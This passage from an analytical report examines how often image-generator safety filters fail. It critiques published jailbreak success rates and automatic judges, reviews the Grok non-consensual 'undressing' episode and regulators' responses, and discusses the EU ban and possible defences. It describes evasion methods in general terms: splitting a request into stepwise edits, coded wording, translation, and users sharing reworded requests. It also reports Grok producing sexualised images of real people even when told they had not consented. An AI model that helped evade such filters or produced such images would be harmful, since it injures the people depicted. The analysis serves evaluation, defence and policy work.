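For the two commercial systems, the four-turn series produced unsafe pictures more often than the single text request did, by 4.9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 9.9 for Gemini. A single edit accounted for more than half of each increase. Going from one edit to a four-turn series added 2.3 points for each system, or about 18 of the 781 scenarios, which could be due to chance. Starting from a picture seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of steps.

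The last three systems in the table are open models, which anyone can download, and they generated pictures however harmful the request was. Splitting the request gained nothing because there were no refusals to avoid. All eight open models that Lee and colleagues tested produced fewer unsafe pictures through four-turn editing than from a single text request, probably because each extra edit gave the model another chance to misinterpret an instruction or spoil the picture. Similarly, Stable Diffusion produced fewer sexual pictures in Dutch because it handled Dutch badly.

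The increase for commercial generators is therefore a net figure. Some series failed because the model lost track of the edits, and others succeeded because the filters missed something they would have caught in a single request. As generators get better at following long series of edits, fewer attempts will fail for the first reason, and the unsafe share could rise even if the filters stay the same.

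A 2024 attack paper that Kulkarni and Tawade cite reports a far larger advantage for step-by-step requests, which succeeded in over 60% of cases, compared with about 14% for single-request attacks. The smaller gaps in *UniSAFE* are better evidence of the effect of splitting a request, because every version of a scenario had the same target. But those gaps are averages over seven categories of harm. Lee and colleagues found the models relatively robust on sexual content and much weaker on violence, so the overall rates probably overstate how often a series of edits produces a prohibited sexual picture.

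## How often do filters fail, and can the figures be trusted?

Published estimates of how often filters on image generators fail vary widely. In April 2026, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues reported success rates of up to 74.47% for requests written in ordinary language, in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*. In September 2026, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that at most 13% of their prompts produced nudity on DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2, counting only images in which people had confirmed it. When they re-tested earlier methods with published success rates of up to about 30%, the rates fell to nearly zero.

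Both teams report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that produce prohibited content. That share depends on what counts as an attempt, which content and systems the researchers test, and who judges the pictures. The teams differed on all four, so their figures of 74% and 13% measure different things.

### What the two studies counted

The 74.47% comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, and is the highest result for the team's own prompts. Each prompt produced four pictures and counted as a success if Q16, an automatic judge of inappropriate images, marked any of them as unsafe. The rate was 54.95% with one picture per prompt, and 66.89% with four pictures and a different judge.

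Mustafa and colleagues also tested Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, with 150 attempts for each of five types of request, and report rates from 49.33% to 74.00%. These systems matter more to the public than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the results are harder to interpret. The researchers name three automatic judges for Stable Diffusion and otherwise mention only "existing safety checkers and qualitative inspection". They count "restricted or unsafe content" without defining the term by any company's rules, so they may have counted pictures that the operator allows.

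Some of the paper's numbers also can't be right. Four of the twenty rates for these systems can't come from 150 attempts. A rate of 62.33%, for example, would mean 93.5 successes. In the Stable Diffusion results, one printed average is 35.54%, but the three rates behind it (57.58%, 43.38% and 35.62%) average 45.53%. The paper is therefore weak evidence of how often the filters failed, though these problems don't mean that the filters worked well.

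Kharlapenko and colleagues made three pictures from each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one showed explicit female nudity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the pictures, and then people reviewed them.

| System | Successful prompts, by Gemini's score | Successful prompts, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2, default setting | 5.06% | 3.27% |
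| Leonardo.ai | 46.10% | 40.1% |

The 13% maximum excludes Leonardo.ai, a commercial generator on which the same team, using the same definition, confirmed a rate of 40.1%. That rate comes from the team's initial search for prompts that worked, in which the other three systems had confirmed rates of only 5.16%, 5.72% and 1.52%. The higher rates for those three come from a later stage, which reused the most successful approaches.

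Counting pictures instead of prompts could lower the rates again. If 13.33% of prompts succeeded and each prompt produced three pictures, the share of pictures with nudity was between 4.44% (one picture per successful prompt) and 13.33% (all three).

The ceiling also applies only to nudity. For other kinds of content, Kharlapenko and colleagues usually multiplied Gemini's rate by the share of its flags that people had confirmed in a sample. By that estimate, 47.0% of self-injury prompts succeeded on Nano Banana 2 and 31.0% of prompts for hateful pictures on GPT-Image-2. On DALL·E 3, people checked the self-injury pictures directly and confirmed a rate of 0.9%. A system can therefore have one of the lowest rates for one category and one of the highest for another.

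This reference also covers more than nudity. If a generator put a real woman in a bikini without her consent, the picture would break several companies' rules but would not count as a success in this test.

### How retries raise the rate

People who don't get the picture they want can try again. If each try has the same chance of success, *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

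1 − (1 − p)^k

With an invented chance of 3% per try, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 60% |
| 100 | 95% |

The same filter could thus have a published failure rate of 3% or 60%, depending on whether the researchers allowed one try or thirty.

In practice, tries are rarely independent, because some prompts work nearly every time and others almost never do. If each picture in Mustafa and colleagues' study had an independent 54.95% chance of success, about 96% of prompts would have succeeded at least once in four pictures, but only 74.47% did. In the extreme case, 3 prompts out of 100 always work and the rest never do, so only 3% succeed even after thirty tries each. An average success rate of 3% per try can therefore mean that anywhere from 3% to about 60% of prompts succeed at least once in thirty tries.

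Tests on chatbots show that repeating a harmful request can raise the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, and used another language model to judge the results. The judge counted no successes when they sent each request once. When they sent each request 100 times with the same wording, it counted half of the requests as successes.

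Unequal numbers of tries can make one method look better than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examine a chatbot study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study had generated 392 responses per request for its own method but only one final response for the rival. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated unaltered requests 50 times with a setting that makes responses more varied. By their judge, 83% of the requests succeeded, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 elaborate methods.

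Neither of the two image studies measured the figure an operator would most like to know, which is the share of people trying to make a prohibited picture who eventually get one. That share depends on how long they keep trying, how they reword their requests and whether the operator suspends them.

### Judges that miss nudity or see it everywhere

Large tests produce too many pictures for people to check, so most researchers use software to judge them. A common choice is NudeNet, a free program that detects exposed body parts. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026), for example, counts a picture as exposed if NudeNet gives any body part on its list a score of at least 0.50. Other researchers use general models, such as InternVL2, that can answer questions about a picture.

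Kharlapenko and colleagues compared these judges with people on 189 DALL·E 3 pictures, 53 of which people had labelled as explicit. NudeNet's precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 0.67, and its recall (the share of real violations it found) was 0.08. At those rates, for every 100 real violations, it would find 8 and raise about 4 false alarms. InternVL2 had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.79, so it found most of the violations, but most of its flags were wrong.

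| Judge, nudity on DALL·E 3 | Found, per 100 real violations | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8 | 92 | about 4 |
| InternVL2 | 79 | 21 | about 147 |
| Q16 | 57 | 43 | about 154 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the team's criteria | 70 | 30 | about 34 |

The 74.47% rate is based on Q16's classifications. Q16 did better on pictures from Leonardo.ai, with a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.87, so its poor results on DALL·E 3 don't prove that it misclassified the pictures from Stable Diffusion. But they do mean that a rate based on Q16 alone needs to be checked by people, and the 74.47% rate hasn't been.

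Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a judge will report on average:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted pictures that the judge flags. In the DALL·E 3 sample, it works out at about 57% for InternVL2 and 1.5% for NudeNet. If 5% of a generator's pictures really showed nudity, InternVL2 would flag about 58% of all its pictures and NudeNet about 2%. The contrast would probably be smaller in a random sample, because Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately included many pictures with high scores, which are harder to judge. NudeNet's precision is also very uncertain, since it appears to have flagged only six of the 189 pictures.

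Disagreements of this size occur in practice. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) measured how often a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo produced nudity after its developers had trained it not to. The rate was 3.2% according to NudeNet and 43.1% according to another common checker.

Using the same judge for every system doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet it reports failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because its errors are mostly missed violations for the first system and mostly false alarms for the second.

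The three AI judges in Lee and colleagues' test of step-by-step edits rank systems better than most. Their scores have a correlation of 0.962 with human ratings, but that figure is based on 20 averages rather than individual pictures. Judges can also put systems in the same order as people do while giving higher or lower scores. For edits by Qwen-Image, people gave an average severity of 1.92 out of 3, and one of the judges gave 2.29.

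An automatic search for prompts makes a judge's errors worse because it keeps whatever the judge rewards, including harmless pictures wrongly scored as violations, and then produces more like them. When Kharlapenko and colleagues trained prompt-writing models against weak judges, the models' scores rose without a matching rise in real violations.

Human review lowered the rate for DALL·E 3 from 24.44% to a confirmed 13.33% by removing false alarms. It didn't recover violations that Gemini, the judge, had missed, because people apparently reviewed only the pictures it had flagged. Gemini found 70% of the explicit pictures in the DALL·E 3 sample. If it also missed 30% of the successful prompts, the true rate would be about 19%.

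The figures also depend on Gemini's threshold. On a larger set of 582 pictures, raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but cut recall from 0.84 to 0.39. Some other models were unusable as judges because they refused to score pictures; GPT-4.1 refused 242 of the 582. A study that leaves out such refusals may leave out its most explicit pictures.

### How far people agree

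All these comparisons use human labels as the standard, and people don't always agree on them. In the study by Kharlapenko and colleagues, usually three or four people rated each picture as having no violation or only a weak one, as borderline, or as explicit. Only "explicit" counted as a success. The raters received little guidance and no detailed examples.

The team measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

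κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here *P* is the average share of pairs of raters who gave a picture the same label, and *Pₑ* is the share expected if they had assigned the same mix of labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If pairs agreed 75% of the time and 50% agreement was expected by chance, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

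Raters agreed most about nudity, where kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the system. That is about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and the team describes it as moderate. Kappa was 0.38 for self-injury and 0.24 for hateful pictures.

Much of the disagreement may be about where borderline ends and explicit begins, and moving that line would change the success rate even if the pictures stayed the same. Kappa would probably be lower for sexualised pictures of clothed people, because raters would have to judge pose and context as well as skin.

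All the raters belonged to the team that wrote the paper. The team works for White Circle, which sells AI safety services and could benefit from showing that commercial filters fail and that rival ways of testing them are unreliable. The results are still useful, and they include low failure rates for the largest companies' systems. But ratings from independent people who didn't know which system had made each picture would be more convincing. The team planned to publish its criteria for judging nudity, which would let others repeat that part of the work.

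### Why the earlier rates collapsed

Kharlapenko and colleagues first ran earlier methods with the kind of judge their designers had used, then scored the same pictures with Gemini. The clearest result comes from a model the team ran on its own computers with a fairly permissive filter. The original type of judge counted 55 of 75 prompts as successes (73.3%), while Gemini counted 5 (6.7%). The whole drop comes from the change of judge, since the prompts and pictures were identical.

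A second comparison, on DALL·E 3, changes both the tool used to judge the pictures and the unit counted, from prompts to pictures. NudeNet counted 17 of 33 prompts as successes (52%), while Gemini found 3 violating pictures among 990 (0.3%). Those 3 pictures came from one, two or three prompts, so Gemini's per-prompt rate would be between 3% and 9%. That is still a large fall from 52%, but a smaller one than the fall to 0.3%.

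Three other methods failed for a different reason. Their results on older open models didn't carry over to a commercial service with several layers of filtering. On the older models, the team reproduced success rates of 92% to 100%, compared with the 96% to 100% reported by the methods' designers. On DALL·E 3, all three had a success rate of zero according to both their own judge and human review, so the choice of judge made no difference.

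The team that ran these re-tests had its own method to promote, and it sometimes had to rebuild a rival method from a published description or replace prompts that were not public. OpenAI may also have blocked some of the known prompts since the original studies. A rate of zero in 2026 therefore shows that the old rate is a poor guide to the current service, but it doesn't prove that the method never worked.

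Success rates for translated requests can be just as misleading, depending on how responses are judged. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into four low-resource languages and sent them to three open chatbots. A simple judge that looked for common refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%). A language model that checked whether the chatbot had given a specific, convincing answer counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of one chatbot's responses and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The equivalent for images is a generator that accepts a foreign-language request but draws something unrelated.

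### When the test requests are the problem

A test can also inflate the failure rate by including requests that no rule forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large chatbot study. One, under "Adult Content", was for tips on using adult dating apps, and a chatbot that answered helpfully counted as having failed. Some categories, including this one, had failure rates of 80% to 94% before anyone applied a method for getting past the safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) partly addresses this problem by reporting the rate for unmodified requests alongside the attack success rate, so readers can see how much the method added.

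Measures of overblocking also depend on the test material. When Yang and colleagues sent harmless instructions with the safe pictures in their main test, Nano Banana refused 10.9% of the requests and GPT Image 1 mini refused 7.0%. Many of those pictures had subjects close to a prohibited one. With 200 ordinary photographs, the refusal rates were 3.6% and 0.7%. The lower rates are probably nearer to what most users experience, while the higher rates matter more to people who regularly work with sensitive subjects, such as artists and health educators.

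Yang and colleagues counted decisions, not results, so their acceptance rates can't stand in for the share of edits that end in prohibited content.

### A low rate and many users

The best evidence suggests that the largest companies' current filters stop most deliberate attempts to get nudity from a written request. The confirmed success rate of such attempts on GPT-Image-2 is 3.27%. OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, which used different prompts and a different judge, found that 2.07% of sexual prompts produced a violating picture. Many published methods no longer work on these services, and their old success rates greatly overstate the risk from anyone who copies those methods now.

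A rate of 3.27% still let a determined team succeed repeatedly. The final stage on GPT-Image-2 used up to 1,500 pictures, or about 500 prompts, and roughly 16 of those prompts produced confirmed nudity. Kharlapenko and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates. With about 500 prompts, the true rate behind the 13.33% measured for DALL·E 3 could be about 11% to 17% from chance alone, and the real uncertainty is larger because many prompts resembled one another.

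The number of attempts matters more than these margins. If 100,000 people each make ten serious attempts in a week and 3% of the attempts succeed, they would obtain 30,000 prohibited pictures. A person who appears in one of those pictures can be harmed by it even though the filter blocked the other 97% of attempts. Ordinary users would probably succeed less often per attempt than a research team running an automatic search, but they can share whatever works, and anyone with similar software can run a search too.

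### The failure without a good rate

There is no good figure for how often filters miss step-by-step edits. For coded wording, Kharlapenko and colleagues give human-checked rates for single written requests but don't separate slang from other rewording. For language, there are acceptance rates for DALL·E 3 in 27 languages, hand grades for pictures made from Dutch prompts and, for code-mixing, the share of text-filter verdicts that changed after translation. These figures have serious gaps, but each measures something specific on a reasonable number of requests.

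The closest figures for gradual edits are the overall rates from Lee and colleagues, but only 113 of the scenarios in the paper's breakdown are sexual, and about half of those involve sexual violence or exploitation. The uploaded and intermediate pictures were all AI-generated, so the test provides little evidence about photographs of real people. Yang and colleagues tested only single edits, and Kulkarni and Tawade tried only one purely gradual series.

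The lack of a rate doesn't mean that the problem is rare. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised pictures on X, finds that people often made them by gradually altering ordinary or publicly available photographs. To calculate a failure rate from such cases, researchers would also need to know how many people tried the same thing without success.

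## What happened when Grok's filters were tightened in public?

Outsiders can rarely compare a filter's results before and after a change, because they seldom know when it changed. Grok is an exception. In late 2025, people on X began using it to alter pictures of women, without their consent, to show them in bikinis and underwear. X announced restrictions in January 2026, and several groups examined the images Grok produced before and after. On X, the share of images showing people in little clothing fell sharply. The output of Grok's separate app and website changed much less, and some users there turned to coded wording.

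### Half of the pictures

Anyone on X could reply to a photograph, tag Grok's account and ask for an altered version, which Grok then posted publicly. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for requests to undress people and dated the first recent successful one to 17 December. By 30 December there were hundreds of requests.

On 2 January, Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, collected about 20,000 pictures that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January in response to requests from about 8,500 users. Bouchaud did not filter the pictures by content and used Google's Gemini to label each one. Based on these labels, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports that 53% of the pictures showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

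Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok for any purpose. About 95% were replies to other posts, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. Most of the people in the edited photographs therefore probably had not asked for the edit.

The sample is large, and nobody picked the pictures for being shocking, so it is good evidence of what Grok was posting that week. Bouchaud describes it as not exhaustive, and the label is only a rough guide to harm. The label would include a woman who asked Grok to show her in a swimsuit in her own picture, but leave out a clothed woman in a degrading pose. Bouchaud checked 100 pictures by hand and got matching proportions, but a check of that size could be off by ten percentage points by chance, so the result can't be more precise than "about half".

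Gemini classified 2% of the pictures as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those pictures by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised pictures between 29 December and 9 January, or roughly 250,000 a day. About 23,000 of the 3 million appeared to show children. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 an hour over one day, or 160,000 a day. The two may have defined "sexualised" differently, but their figures are of the same order of magnitude.

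### The drop on X

By 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's pictures on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from 53% to below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). AI Forensics gives no sample size for the later figure, but the fall is too large to be chance unless the sample was tiny.

In the first sample, 53 of every 100 pictures showed minimal attire. If people kept asking for the same things and the other 47 pictures still went through, a filter would have had to block about nine in ten of the revealing pictures, leaving about 5, for their share to fall to 10%.

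People's requests may have changed, though. On 9 January, X limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. Verified users made 22% of the pictures before that date and almost all afterwards, so the two samples come from different groups of people.

The paywall alone could explain the whole drop only if revealing pictures had made up less than 10% of subscribers' images and about 65% of everyone else's. That is unlikely because X pays some subscribers for engagement, which The Quint describes as a motive for posting such pictures. New filtering is the better explanation, although bad publicity may also have deterred some users.

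On 14 January, the last day of the second sample, X announced its ban on editing real people into revealing clothing. The ban also applied to paying subscribers, according to a statement quoted in Kapoor (2026), *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. If the new measures caused the drop, X must have switched on at least some of them before announcing them.

The new filter was also narrow. In an analysis published on 22 January, The New York Times (2026) found that Grok now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still depicted them in other revealing clothing. AI Forensics might not count some of those pictures as minimal attire, so the fall in its figure may overstate the fall in sexualised pictures. The Quint reported that by late January users had also begun asking Grok to change women's bodies, hair and race, which a rule about revealing clothing doesn't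 obviously cover.

### The app and the website

Grok also runs as an app and a website, where pictures are private unless the user shares them. Its image tool there, Grok Imagine, produced far more explicit material than Grok's account on X did. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X*, published in January, used a cache of about 1,200 Imagine links, plus others that Google had indexed or that users had posted on a deepfake pornography forum. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content it analysed showed nudity or sexual activity.

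These collections prove that the app and website could produce such pictures, but not how often they did. People who share links, especially on a pornography forum, are not typical users, so the "overwhelming majority" of these conversations can't be compared with the 53% on X, where Bouchaud could collect public pictures without relying on anyone to share them.

The January restrictions did not cover the app or website, according to the Times. Nine Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot, as described in the agency's *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The six men and three women, based in the United States and Britain, uploaded photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed. They asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and told it that the person in the photograph had not consented.

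| Reuters' requests | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised pictures produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |
| No sexualised picture | 10 (18%) | 14 (33%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first round, the reporters also warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. In 17, they told it that they would use the picture to degrade the person. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from a change to Grok or from chance. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten.

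Grok produced no sexualised picture in 24 cases across the two rounds, but it returned a message that the request was inappropriate in only seven of them. In the other 17 it gave no reply, returned a generic error or drew a different person. Some of those may have been technical faults, so the count of 24 probably overstates how often a filter worked.

The results from X and from the chatbot don't contradict each other. AI Forensics counted revealing pictures as a share of everything Grok posted, including pictures for people who didn't want revealing ones. Reuters counted successes among requests that all sought a sexualised picture. Reuters' figure would normally be higher even if both had tested the same product.

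Reuters' test is more useful than the samples for judging the filter, because the testers controlled what they asked. Its main weakness is that it has no results from before the restrictions, so it can't show how much they helped. The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. Grok usually didn't refuse, even though the reporters had plainly stated the lack of consent.

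### Grok in June

Five months later, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported on hundreds of public Grok Imagine links. Dozens led to sexualised pictures or videos, including some of celebrities and one member of the US Congress. As in January, the sample covered only what users had made public. The links had no dates, so some of the material could have predated the new filters, although people had shared some links on X within days of the report.

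Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and IBTimes UK reported that fewer such pictures were appearing on X. Users of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation. Nobody published a count, but the complaints are useful evidence because these users had good reason to notice whether their requests still worked.

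WIRED also found fully explicit videos of women who appeared to be invented. Users often got this kind of material by describing it indirectly instead of using explicit words. Moriarty found that Midjourney users did much the same.

WIRED also tried the problematic prompts on other chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them, while Gemini refused one but produced a picture of a celebrity for another. Grok therefore still lagged behind its competitors, but it was no longer the only chatbot to let a request through.

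### Four problems, one of them evasion

Grok had no effective safeguard against most of the pictures it made in December and early January, although critics often describe the whole episode as a failure of its filters. Grok typically refused to generate nudity but accepted requests to put people in revealing clothes, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. AI Forensics stressed that "simple and straightforward" requests were enough.

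Nana Nwachukwu, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin who analysed the trend as it happened, told The Quint that a model might mistake a change of clothes for a routine edit. But Grok also carried out openly sexual requests. A filter that recognised plain English would have been enough to stop those, so training it on more slang or more languages would not have helped. The quick fall on X after the restrictions fits this explanation.

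xAI's policy accounts for another part. Since August 2025 Grok had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, and Musk wanted it to allow some nudity of imaginary adults. Explicit videos of invented women may therefore not count as misses, but the policy makes misses more likely elsewhere. A service that bans all nudity can block any picture its image classifier scores as nude. One that allows nudity for invented people has to work out whether the person is real, and a photorealistic picture of an ordinary woman gives it little to go on unless it also checks the uploaded photograph.

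Many people did not need to evade the filters because some products were less protected than others. Someone whose request failed on X in January could try it again in the app. Pictures made there would be private by default, so the number of public images could fall while the abuse continued. Outside researchers would also lose the public sample they had used to measure it.

Evasion mattered once plain requests stopped working. The Quint found users sharing successful requests on Reddit and Discord. When Grok's moderation began blocking a request, they discussed how to alter it. After a filter blocks a known wording, many people look for another, and only one of them has to find it for the others to use it. In Mindgard's later finding on Grok, by contrast, the request contained no hidden meaning to detect. Neither The Quint nor WIRED measured how often altered requests succeeded, so the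 case shows that people evaded Grok's filter but not what share of its failures evasion caused.

### The companies' account

xAI at first described the production of sexualised pictures of minors as an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards", according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). On 3 January Musk put the responsibility on users, who he said would face the same consequences for making illegal content with Grok as for uploading it. He also said that he had seen "literally zero" naked pictures of minors. That doesn't contradict Bouchaud's 30 pictures, most of which showed bikinis or transparent clothing, but it leaves out the kind of picture people were complaining about.

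The companies said the paywall would keep anonymous users from abusing the tool. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction" and left the capability in place. Paying users are easier to identify and punish, but the limit did not stop Grok from carrying out their requests.

X's safety team repeated in April that it prohibited users from making non-consensual explicit deepfakes and from using its tools to undress real people. After WIRED contacted the companies in June, the explicit material it had found on Grok.com became unavailable, and X removed the related links. Neither company answered questions about what had changed between Reuters' two rounds of tests, and xAI repeatedly replied to the news agency with "Legacy Media Lies."

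xAI gave its fullest public account of the fixes to Canada's privacy commissioner. It reported technical changes that stopped users from altering clothing in photographs, and "further proactive checks" to find offending pictures on social media. The commissioner concluded in June that xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards, and that it had not "demonstrated the effectiveness" of the new ones. The drop that AI Forensics measured suggests that the safeguards on X did work to some extent. But xAI could have settled the matter with its own records, which would show how many requests it received, how many it blocked and how many pictures got through, in each product.

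### What the regulators did

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, blocking Grok in January. The Quint reported that people in Indonesia could get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced the restrictions. India's technology ministry demanded a report from X within 72 hours, then sent a second notice because it found the response unsatisfactory. According to Indian government sources, X blocked more than 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

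The larger investigations have moved slowly. Ofcom, Britain's regulator for online platforms, opened one into X on 12 January and was still publishing updates on it in October. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In the United States, California's attorney general ordered X and Grok on 16 January to stop generating non-consensual explicit images, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI asking how it would prevent such images. California's investigation was still under way in February.

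The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The law requires X to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and the Commission can fine X up to 6% of its annual revenue. On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026) still treated the outcome as open in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the law applied to Grok on X but not to Grok's own website and app, where the most explicit pictures were.

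Private lawsuits may cost the company more than any regulator has so far. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok.

### What the EU ban requires of a general image generator

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make certain sexual pictures of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the EU's AI Act. The ban covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

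In the EU, a nudification app is illegal because its purpose is to produce prohibited pictures. Offering a general image generator there is illegal only if two conditions hold. First, prohibited pictures must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using the system without significant technical modification. Second, the provider must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A single prohibited picture therefore doesn't make a generator illegal, but it might be illegal if the same request still produces such pictures after someone has reported it.

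The regulation does not prescribe a particular filter or a maximum miss rate. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal articles, list measures that a provider could use:

- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse;
- checks on prompts and on finished pictures;
- limits on use, and detection of abusive users;
- a way for people to report pictures and have the provider act on them.

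Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider that only asserts that its filters work, as xAI did in Canada, would probably not meet that standard. A provider would also struggle to argue that its safeguards match the state of the art if its generator accepts a plain request that rival systems refuse, as in Reuters' test.

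Providers also have to account for "reasonably foreseeable circumvention" that needs no significant technical modification. Rewording a request, translating it or splitting it into several edits takes no technical skill, and researchers have documented all three, so a provider would struggle to argue that they were unforeseeable. The provider would less likely be responsible if someone downloaded an open model and retrained it. The recitals also allow for differences in how companies release their systems.

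The ban would not have covered most of what happened on X. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly nude adults if no intimate parts are exposed, so this clause does not prohibit ordinary bikini edits or edits that remove a woman's hijab. Reuters' reporters did not ask for full nudity, and most of the pictures Grok made for them would probably have been outside the ban. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, however, so the ban could cover edits that show people in some of the more revealing swimwear. Explicit pictures of invented adults remain legal because they show no identifiable person.

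This leaves a gap for step-by-step editing. The law compares a picture with its earlier version only when the original already shows intimate parts. In that case, an edit is banned only if it increases their exposure or changes the sexual activity shown. But a series of edits that reduces a clothed woman's outfit to underwear never breaks the ban, however much the result differs from her original photograph.

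National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, except that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps off their services. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

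## What makes filters less brittle, and what does it cost?

The EU ban leaves providers to choose their own safeguards, and different safeguards help with different failures. To catch coded wording, a filter has to depend less on the user's exact words. Requests in other languages need to be translated or checked by a filter trained on those languages, and catching a series of small edits requires a filter with access to the earlier ones. Providers can also limit what their generators can draw, or refuse certain edits for all users. Almost all of these measures block some pictures that the rules allow.

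### Softening the words or checking the picture

Prompt rewriting deals with coded wording by replacing the user's words with a milder description. Villa and colleagues measured the effect on DALL·E 3 with 42 harmful English prompts, each tried with three opening instructions. DALL·E 3 accepted 33 in total. The researchers scored the original and rewritten text of each accepted prompt with OpenAI's moderation classifier and combined its scores for 11 categories of harm into one figure. Rewriting lowered that figure by a mean of 64% and a median of 84%.

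The mean is well below the median, so rewriting must have softened some prompts much less than others. For example, reductions of 95%, 90%, 84%, 40% and 11% also have a median of 84% and a mean of 64%. Someone who tried all five prompts could keep the one that rewriting softened by only 11%.

Those scores cover only the text, but OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 looked at the pictures themselves. Thinking mode, which OpenAI trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones, produced violating pictures less than a third as often as standard mode.

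Rewording prompts may give users something they didn't ask for. Cheng and colleagues noticed two patterns when a language model reworded harmless prompts to avoid refusals. Some rewrites added a safe context, such as educational use, and generally kept the meaning. Others replaced the sensitive term with a vaguer one, which often changed the request. Rewrites kept the original meaning less often for prompts about illegal activities (44%) than for sexual ones (66%).

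An image classifier depends less on wording than a prompt filter does. In OpenAI's test, the prompt layer's catch rate was 29 percentage points lower in thinking mode than in standard mode, while the image layer's was only 10 points lower. The violations that remained in thinking mode apparently came from requests that looked less harmful.

Image classifiers also block harmless requests. FLUX1.1 Pro checked the finished picture, and when Cheng and colleagues reworded their harmless prompts in the sexual category, its refusal rate fell only from 62.0% to 41.9%. So users with a legitimate request can't always avoid a refusal by choosing milder words.

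### Translating first, or training on local language

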